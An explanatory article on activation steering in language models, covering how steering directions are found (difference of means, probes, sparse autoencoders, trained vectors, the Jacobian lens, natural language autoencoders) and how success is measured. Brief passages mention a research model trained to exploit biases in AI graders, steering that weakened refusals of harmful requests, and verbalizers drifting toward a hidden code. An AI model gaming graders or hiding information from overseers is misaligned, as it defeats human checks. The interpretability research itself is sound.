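# Steering language models through their internal representations: how often it works and why it fails

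## What is a model's latent space, and what does it mean to intervene in it?

A language model takes in text, computes long lists of numbers from it, and uses them to predict what comes next. Activation steering is a way of controlling the model by changing those numbers while leaving the prompt and the model itself the same. Researchers have found that adding a well-chosen list of numbers to the ones the model computes can change the topic or tone of its answer, or the model's behaviour. Some people want to use the technique to control behaviour with little compute. Others use it as an experiment, because if a list of numbers stands for "dog", adding it should make the model write about dogs. Both uses depend on how often these edits work as intended, and results so far are mixed.

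### From text to vectors

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model predicts text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might be token 1777. A table learned in training turns each token number into a vector, or ordered list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the tokens around it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Braun ran his experiments on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

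Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any point it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing of its own, but it carries information between layers, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the vector at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, while at the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token.

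Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 32-layer model processing a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 of them. A layer's latent space is the space of all activations that could occur there, so each actual activation is one point in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions. The term also covers a re-description of that space learned by an interpretability method. To intervene is to pause the computation at a chosen layer and position, change the activation, and let the remaining layers continue from the new value. Because each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, a vector added from outside has the same form as a layer's own contribution.

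The individual numbers are little help in deciding which way to move the point. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect that entry 212 out of 4,096 is the "cat" number. If the space represents concepts, it more likely does so with directions that each involve many entries.

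### Concepts as directions

That idea predates today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, repeated the sum on the embeddings of a modern language model and found that "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but was not the nearest.

The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) contain a note by the researcher Chris Olah that boils it down to two properties. He calls them "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling". To represent two concepts together, the model adds their vectors; to represent more of a concept, it uses a longer vector in the same direction. As a formula,

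h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where h is the activation, each a is the direction of one concept, and each z is the amount of that concept in the text at hand. Most of the z's are zero, since any one passage touches few of the things a model can represent.

A decent argument for expecting models to store concepts along directions is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so the next layer can extract such a concept in a single step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several. Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong one, that nearly all are. He thinks the weak version is well supported but the strong one is almost certainly false for current models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), for instance, reports that days of the week and months are arranged in circles.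 Steering can work under the weak version, provided the concept being steered is one of those that are approximately directions.

Crowding is a bigger problem for steering. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. Guha gives typical widths of 768 to 8,192 dimensions, against vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and a model presumably needs directions for many things besides tokens. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) recounts that a purely linear network can do no better than keep the most important concepts, one per dimension, and discard the rest.

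Networks with a nonlinear step can store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions and varying how often each concept occurred. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, a text that activates one concept also appears to slightly activate its neighbours, which is called interference. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so the interference seldom does much harm, and the nonlinear step filters out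 some of what remains.

Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results carried over to real networks. Later work makes it likely that they do carry over. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet. Guha points out that the model's activations have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than that.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k out of m concepts are present at once, a width proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and to recover the amount of each with a linear formula, up to a small error. They also proved that a much smaller width would not be enough. If k stays the same, a model can square the number of concepts it stores by doubling its width, but doubling k takes about four times the width. Crowding therefore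 depends more on how many concepts are present in one activation than on how many the model stores, and a steering vector adds one more to that activation.

### Reading and writing

Researchers use a direction to read an activation, which means estimating how much of a concept it contains, or to write to it, which means changing that amount. The usual tool for reading is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation h by the matching entry of a vector b and adds up the products to get the dot product, b·h.

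Garg and colleagues show that the vector that reads a concept need not be the vector that writes it. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation, which steering relies on, is the formula above, with the activation as a sum of directions. Linear accessibility, which probing relies on, is the further claim that a probe can recover the amount of each direction. The first claim does not guarantee the second, and even where both hold, a concept's reading and writing vectors can differ. A probe reads its concept cleanly when it is at nearly a right angle to the *writing* vectors of the other concepts.

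Most edits in the literature use one of three formulas or a swap. In the formulas, v is a direction and v̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1.

- Adding: h → h + αv. The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.
- Removing, by projection: h → h − (v̂·h)v̂. This measures how far the activation extends along v and subtracts exactly that much.
- Clamping to a value c: h → h + (c − v̂·h)v̂. However far the activation extended along v before, it now extends by c. Removal is the case c = 0.

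Researchers often clamp a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction d. To clamp a feature at level c, researchers replace h with h + (c − f)d, where f is the feature's current level as measured by the autoencoder.

Adding shifts every activation by the same vector. The effects of clamping and swapping depend on the activation, so the same clamp can change it a lot on one prompt and barely at all on another. Swapping measures how much of two concepts the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest unchanged. In one demonstration in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it. Swapping the soccer and rugby directions changed its answer from "Soccer"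 to "Rugby".

A space of three dimensions is enough to see what these edits do, including what they do by accident. Let the direction for "cat" be (1, 0, 0), for "dog" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and for "past tense" (0, 0, 1). All three have length 1. Past tense is at right angles to the two animals, but cat and dog overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Now take a passage in the past tense, mostly about a dog, with a cat in the background: one unit of cat, five of dog, two of past tense. By the addition rule its activation is

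1 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 4, 2).

The table gives the vector that results from each edit and that vector's dot product with each of the three directions.

| Edit | Activation | Cat reading | Dog reading | Past-tense reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4, 2) | 4 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Add cat at strength 5 | (9, 4, 2) | 9 | 8.6 | 2 |
| Remove cat | (0, 4, 2) | 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
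| Clamp cat to 10 | (10, 4, 2) | 10 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Swap cat and dog | (5.6, 0.8, 2) | 5.6 | 4 | 2 |

Adding five units along the cat direction also raised the dog reading by three, because the two directions overlap by 0.6. The increase was unintended, but any later layer that reads the dog direction will get the higher value. The past-tense reading stays the same because the past-tense direction overlaps with neither animal direction.

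Removal goes wrong in a less obvious way, by also taking out part of another concept. The passage contained one unit of cat, but its cat reading was 4 because the other three units along the cat direction came from dog. Projection deletes all four units, which leaves a dog reading of 3.2. Removing only the cat unit would have left (3, 4, 2), with a dog reading of 5.

The example also shows that reading a concept correctly can require a different vector from writing it. The probe (1, −0.75, 0) is at right angles to the dog direction, and applying it to the original activation gives 4 − 3 = 1, the true amount of cat. But steering by adding the probe vector would add some cat and remove some dog. The swap in the table avoids this interference between cat and dog because it starts from their true amounts, 1 and 5. It does not prevent interference with a third concept that overlaps with either.

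An overlap of 0.6 is far larger than the usual overlap between unrelated concepts. In models with well-separated embeddings, Guha puts the overlap between unrelated tokens at up to about 0.09. With that overlap, a push of strength 5 would shift an untargeted concept by less than half a unit. But a real direction has many thousands of untargeted concepts, and related concepts overlap more. Braun cites the old word-vector result that "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", and a 2023 finding that steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

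### Where the practice came from

Steering in its present form is only a few years old. In 2022, according to Braun's history, Subramani and colleagues used optimisation to search for vectors that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a chosen sentence. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found directions representing the state of the board in a small model trained on the board game Othello, and changed which moves the model predicted by adding or subtracting them. The same year Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which needs no optimisation and shifted the sentiment of a model's output using a single pair of words. The method runs the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", subtracts one activation from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes.

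In well-known work from 2024, Templeton and colleagues identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They showed that turning up such features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

Prompting and fine-tuning are older ways to control a model. Prompting changes the input tokens, and the model computes its activations from them in the normal way. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what every layer does, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again. Steering changes only the activations as the model runs, so the original model is back when the additions stop. Unlike prompting, it requires access to the model's internals. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) say steering is attractive because it needs far less data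 than fine-tuning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But they mainly warn that many steering methods proved unreliable under more thorough testing and often failed outside the setting they were built for.

Given a first line of verse that ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to plan a second line ending in "rabbit". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) added a vector at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, to change the planned "rabbit" to "mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

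## How do researchers find the direction to push?

The vector that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" came from an edited description in English, and the direction for rugby came from the model's derivatives. Researchers make most steering vectors more simply. They collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, run the model on both, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Every method produces a list of a few thousand numbers, but the methods choose those numbers for different purposes. Some methods are designed to find the direction that best detects a concept, others to find the direction that best produces it, and autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the model's activations. A direction can work very well for one of these purposes and hardly at all for another.

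### Subtracting averages

Suppose the aim is to make a model use emojis. This is one of 150 concepts that Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to steer towards in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* For each concept they generated 50 texts that show it and 50 that do not. The model reads every text, and the researchers record its activation at one chosen layer. The difference-of-means vector is then

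v = (average activation on the 50 texts with emojis) − (average activation on the 50 without).

While the model writes, they add αv to its activation at every new token.

Activation Addition, the method from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that used "Love" and "Hate", is the smallest case, with one example on each side. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) extended it to many pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in a pair differ by a single token. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives the formula for n pairs as

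v = (1/n) × Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)],

with each activation h read at the last token of its prompt. The last token is a sensible place to look because an activation reflects only the text up to its own position, so no earlier one can reflect the whole prompt. Whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, such as their subject or format, largely cancels in the subtraction, and the quirks of any single pair shrink in the average.

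This recipe has several variations, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two of them. Inference-Time Intervention works inside the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. It trains a small classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones, selects the heads where the classifier is most accurate, and shifts each selected head along its own difference of means. Another variation collects the differences between contrasting examples and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most.

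This method assumes that the two sets of texts differ only in the target concept. They often differ in other ways too, and *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, points out that the vector then mixes the concept with whatever else varied. If the emoji texts are also chattier, adding the vector will make the model chattier too. The method also assumes that the concept shifts activations the same way in every example. Braun found that for some behaviours the differences from individual examples point in inconsistent directions, so their average describes none of them well.

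*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that adding αv does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can produce far more of it on one prompt than on another.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that favors the difference of means, v, over other combinations of the same data. The proof assumes that later layers read the concept linearly, by taking the dot product of the activation with some vector w that the researcher does not know. If w reads the concept at all, it must give a higher score to the average positive example than to the average negative one, so w·v is positive. Adding v therefore raises the reading for every such w, while any other direction would fail to raise it for some possible w. The proof guarantees only the sign of the effect, which could be tiny,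 and puts no limit on what else the push changes.

### Training a probe on the same examples

A linear probe is trained on the same labelled activations. It uses the weight vector w that best separates the two groups, instead of averaging the activations. In Fan and colleagues' version, the probe turns the dot product w·h into a probability that the text shows the concept, and training adjusts w until those probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then use w as the steering vector.

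Garg and colleagues' distinction between reading and writing vectors matters here because the same data can yield very different directions. Suppose activations have only two entries. In texts that show the concept, the first entry is 4 higher on average than in texts that don't, and the second is 1 higher. Within each group, the two entries vary independently, with a standard deviation of 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

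The difference of means is (4, 1), which points mostly along the first entry. But the second entry separates the groups better, because its averages are two standard deviations apart, while the first entry's are only one standard deviation apart. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance of that entry, which gives (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). This points mostly along the second entry, about 72 degrees from the difference of means.

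Adding (4, 1) to an activation at the centre of one group takes it to the centre of the other. A push of the same length along the probe's direction raises the first entry by only 0.26 and the second by 4.1. The second increase is eight standard deviations, so that entry ends up at a value the model has probably never produced by itself.

With thousands of entries that vary together, the division becomes a matrix operation. The probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions between the two extremes:

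w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, scaled to length 1.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher sets. A small λ gives a direction close to the probe's, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. The researchers tried the whole range on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of Yelp reviews. A direction could look good only because it disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

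In every model, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. This held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the range had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering.

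A probe fitted with no correction at all can be far worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out why. Describe the activations by their principal directions, along which they vary independently of each other. The weight that a regression probe gives to each of these is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the activations + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose the activations barely vary along some direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target will still not be exactly zero. With λ = 0 the formula divides that small accident by an even smaller variance, and the direction gets a huge weight. A positive λ stops the denominator from falling so low.

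Emneby and colleagues tested probes with and without a penalty on Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 prompts about the year a named person was born. To test a probe's direction, they took the activation for one person, such as someone born in the 1920s, and replaced its component along that direction with the component from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move towards the 1980s. The probe without a penalty accounted for 93% of the variation in birth years, but transplanting its component left the predictions as far from the second person's decade as doing nothing. A penalised probe accounted for only 75% of the variation, but transplanting its component roughly halved the squared error. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions, because choosing by how accurately the probe reads birth years would have led to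 the wrong probe.

The length of a difference-of-means vector is the distance between two averages, but the length of a probe vector depends on how training scaled it. On two of Fan and colleagues' three models, the probe vector needed a steering strength (α) about 20 times larger for a comparable effect. A value of α therefore means little by itself, and many later papers multiply a vector of length 1 by the length of the activation instead.

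### Learning a dictionary without labels

With contrasting examples, researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder instead finds many candidate directions, and researchers then work out what they represent. It is trained on the activations that the language model produces on a large body of ordinary text.

The network has two layers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the version used in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z of feature levels:

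z = JumpReLU(h W_enc + b_enc).

JumpReLU keeps every entry that reaches a learned threshold and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec.

Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every feature used. Researchers hope that training will give recurring concepts their own features, because that should be the most efficient way to rebuild many different activations from a few features each. This assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims.

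So every feature has two vectors, an encoder column that detects it and a decoder row that writes it. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the decoder row because the encoder column, like a probe, may rely on patterns that help tell texts apart but aren't part of the concept.

To steer by clamping, researchers run the encoder on h to get z, then the decoder on z to get ĥ. They compute the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, which is what the autoencoder failed to capture. They then set the chosen feature's level to a fixed value c, leave the other levels alone, decode again, add e back, and pass the result to the next layer. The other terms cancel, so the change is the same (c − f)d as in the earlier formula for clamping. Leaving out e would delete part of the activation at every token, causing damage unrelated to the chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token and pick the best value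 between 100 and 575 for each feature, because some features need a harder push than others.

Training leaves the features unlabelled. Usually another language model writes a short description of each feature, based on the texts on which that feature is most active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had added tags such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. They labelled the feature with a tag if that share passed a threshold on most posts with the tag and on few without it.

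Either kind of label describes the texts that activate a feature, which may not match the feature's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well they track the input and how well they affect the output. Most did well on one score or the other, and only a few did well on both. So someone who searches the dictionary for "baseball" and clamps the first match may get a feature that recognises baseball but does little to make the model write about it. Jørgensen and Hansen guard against this by discarding features with a low output score before they assign labels.

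A concept may also have no feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but investigators using it did not find one for the idea behind all these behaviors, that graders have biases to exploit.

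### Training the vector on the model's answers

None of the methods so far tests a direction's effect on the output while it is building the direction. The obvious alternative is to treat the steering vector as the thing to train. The researcher freezes the model's weights, starts from a random vector v, and writes down the answers that the steered model ought to give. Gradient descent then adjusts v to make those answers more likely:

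choose v to maximise Σ log p(y | x, v),

where x is a prompt, y is the wanted answer to it, and p is the probability of that answer with v added at the chosen layer. Each round of training runs the model forward to get the probability and backward to find how each entry of v affects it. On Llama 2 7B this adjusts 4,096 numbers and leaves about seven billion alone. Subramani and colleagues' GPT-2 vectors were an early case, with a single wanted sentence. Training on many prompts at once gives a vector for a behaviour. The objective can also include unwanted answers and push their probability down.

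In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced ReFT-r1, a vector trained to both detect a concept and steer towards it. According to *HyperSteer* (2025), ReFT-r1 measures how much of the concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the learned vector w and setting negative results to zero. The highest measurements on a set of evaluation texts then determine how strongly to add the same w when steering. Every new concept needs its own training run. *HyperSteer* avoids this by training a language model to produce the steering vector directly from a written instruction.

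Researchers can also train a direction on the outcome of an intervention instead of the wording of an answer. Distributed Alignment Search, which Emneby and colleagues used for comparison in their birth-year experiment, starts from a random direction u. It transplants one person's component along u into the activation for another person, measures how far the model's predicted decade is from the right one, and adjusts u to reduce the error. The direction it found accounts for about 31% of the variation in birth years, far less than either probe, but transplanting along it brought the predictions closer to the right decade than transplanting along either probe's direction.

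However, the objective rewards any v that produces the wanted answers, whether or not the model itself uses that direction for the concept. A vector trained on a narrow set of prompts may also depend on what those prompts have in common. Trained vectors are therefore better evidence of what steering can achieve than of the model's concepts. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses them to test what steering can achieve. If a difference-of-means vector fails and a trained one works, the method of finding the direction was at fault. If the trained vector also fails, the problem is more likely with adding a single vector at that point in the model.

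### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens computes how a small change to an activation in the middle of the model would change the words that come out. It does this for every token in the vocabulary at once, without needing examples of a behaviour or desired answers.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Take an activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and the vector at the final layer at the same or a later position t′. Each entry of the Jacobian states how much one number in the final vector changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, it is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens as an average of these matrices:

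J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, later positions t′, and prompts.

By default, researchers calculate the lens from 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. For each prompt, they run the model forward once and then backward once for each number in the final vector. If that vector has 4,096 numbers, the calculation takes about four million backward passes, but researchers can run these in batches and need to do the calculation only once per model. Far fewer prompts give a usable lens. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten were enough to beat the older lenses at finding concepts the model was using but had not written down. For that model, the researchers also left out the last layer because including it sometimes made the readings noisier.

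The unembedding matrix, W_U, is the fixed matrix that produces the token scores at the end. It has one row per token, so the product W_U J_ℓ does too, and each row of that product is a J-lens direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the direction for a token as J_ℓᵀu, where u is the vector the model uses to score that token at the end. Researchers read an activation by applying J_ℓ and the model's usual final steps, then looking at the top tokens. They steer by adding a token's direction, subtracting it, or swapping it for another.

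Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives an older tool, the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. The J-lens also has limits in early layers, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers.

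Averaging matters because, on a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the effects of that particular prompt. If the prompt asks for opposites, a push towards "hot" may well raise the score of "cold". Suppose one direction raises the score of "hot" by 3 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, while a second direction raises it by 1 on every prompt. On half the prompts, the first direction looks three times better, but its average over all prompts is 0 and the second's is 1, so the lens keeps the second.

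The J-lens direction is the best one on average, but it may be mediocre on a given prompt. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that, for a small push of given length, no other direction raises the token's score more on average across contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any single Jacobian in it, and they show that in four open models it does not.

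Ostrow and colleagues also worked out what kind of direction still has a large effect after the averaging. A direction's total effect in the lens is the product of three quantities: how much a push along it grows by the last layer, how steady the effect is across token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. The topic of a document scores high on steadiness because it stays the same for many tokens, while the type of the current word scores low. How much the activations vary along a direction does not affect whether the lens selects it. This is almost the reverse of a sparse autoencoder, which has to use its features to represent whatever accounts for most of the variation.

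Using a Jacobian for steering also assumes that its estimate holds for larger changes. A Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, and a push strong enough to change an answer is seldom very small.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens directions can reproduce practically any activation, and a mixture that uses all of them is uninformative. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore allows only a few directions at a time, usually at most 25, and no negative amounts. An algorithm picks the directions and amounts that come closest to the activation, and the resulting vector is the activation's J-space component. This component typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. Researchers can split a steering vector in the same way, into its J-space component and a remainder, and test each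 separately. For vectors built from prompts of the form "Tell me about" some concept, the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

The J-lens can name only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". The same study proposes a template lens for such words. Claude writes short passages that each stop just before the word would come, and the researchers average the activations at the end of those passages. They then subtract the average for other words and multiply by the inverse of a covariance matrix. This is nearly the same as Sadeghi and Becker's formula when it is set close to a probe, and the result is in effect a probe for "the model is about to say this word". Like a probe, it sometimes picks up the eventual answer in layers where the model is still working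 on an intermediate step. The researchers also have to fix its vocabulary of about 12,700 words in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction for each candidate phrase from the text of the phrase alone.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has the same aim as a sparse one, to rebuild activations from a compressed description, but the description is a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token in it. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation h, and the verbalizer writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear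 map plus a constant converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction. Training tries to make

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

as small as possible on average.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary supervised learning, with the description as input and the original activation as target. The verbalizer is harder to train because gradients do not pass through a choice of words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, each is scored by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely.

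They report quality as the fraction of variance explained, where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder on the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 0.63 on web and chat text, but only 0.30 on passages where the model was reasoning through a problem.

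The objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation, so the verbalizer could use a private code that the reconstructor can decipher. In early runs that started from untrained copies, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for straying too far. The training on summaries alone gives 0.3 to 0.4 of variance explained. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning. Descriptions still contain false details, which matters more for reading a model than for steering it.

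More training does not reliably produce better descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked autoencoders for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Everything they measured improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention how the model was solving a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that short descriptions leave this information out because it helps reconstruction too little.

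To get a steering vector, the researcher has the verbalizer describe an activation, edits the description, and runs both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions is the direction:

Δ = reconstructor(edited text) − reconstructor(original text).

The edit to the activation is then h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where α is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. For the rhyme, the researchers changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Subtracting one reconstruction from the other is safer than replacing h with the reconstruction of the edited text, because errors shared by both reconstructions cancel.

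The method relies on the reconstructor responding to an edited description the way the model would respond to a real change of plan. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions whether it does, because the reconstructor computes the state of a model that has just read a description of a plan, not the state of a model that has the plan. Only the learned map at the end of the reconstructor connects the two states.

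A vector made this way belongs to one token in one text. Vitenko used the method to build a reusable direction for making a model check its work less often. A single solution to a competition maths problem had 35 places where the next paragraph began with a word like "Wait" or "But". At each one, the last paragraph of the verbalizer's description was a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced it with a stock paragraph predicting that the solution would continue, computed the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged all 35. Vitenko did not test hand-written descriptions in place of the verbalizer's, so it is unclear how much the verbalizer contributed.

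This method takes more computation to set up than the others. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. After that, describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of text.

| Method | Supervision needed | Cost | What it can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Contrasting texts for each concept | One run of the model per text | Anything that contrasting texts can illustrate |
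| Linear probe | The same texts, with labels | The same, plus fitting a classifier | The same, but chosen for detecting the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training; labels come afterwards | High: a large dictionary for each layer | Recurring patterns that happen to get a feature |
| Trained vector | Prompts with wanted answers or outcomes | A training run for each concept | Any behaviour with a clear target |
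| J-lens | None, only general text | One large calculation per model, then very cheap | Words that are a single token |
| Natural language autoencoder | None for the activations; written summaries to start training | Very high: two language models to train | Anything that fits in a few paragraphs |

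## What counts as a successful intervention?

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B towards myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards. One prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year. The text to continue ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the steered model continued with "latter option". Judged by that text, the intervention failed, but the model had given "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each, and "shorter" and "short" another 16% combined. Without steering, "latter" had 31% and "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. Steering had changed the probabilities a great deal, and sampling again would more likely than not have produced an impatient answer.

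Researchers have several measures of success, and this intervention passes some and fails others. A success rate therefore means little without its definition.

### Rating the whole answer

Fan and colleagues give every steered answer one of three labels. An answer is under-steered if the concept is missing, successful if it contains the concept and coherently answers the prompt, and over-steered if it no longer answers coherently. If the prompt asks what machine learning is and the steering vector is for emojis, an ordinary definition is under-steered, a definition with an emoji or two is successful, and a long row of emojis is over-steered. Separating the two failures is useful because under-steering calls for a stronger intervention and over-steering for a weaker one. However, the labels don't grade successful answers, so a clumsy one counts as much as a natural one.

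AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses grades. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i), and how fluent it is (f). The score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

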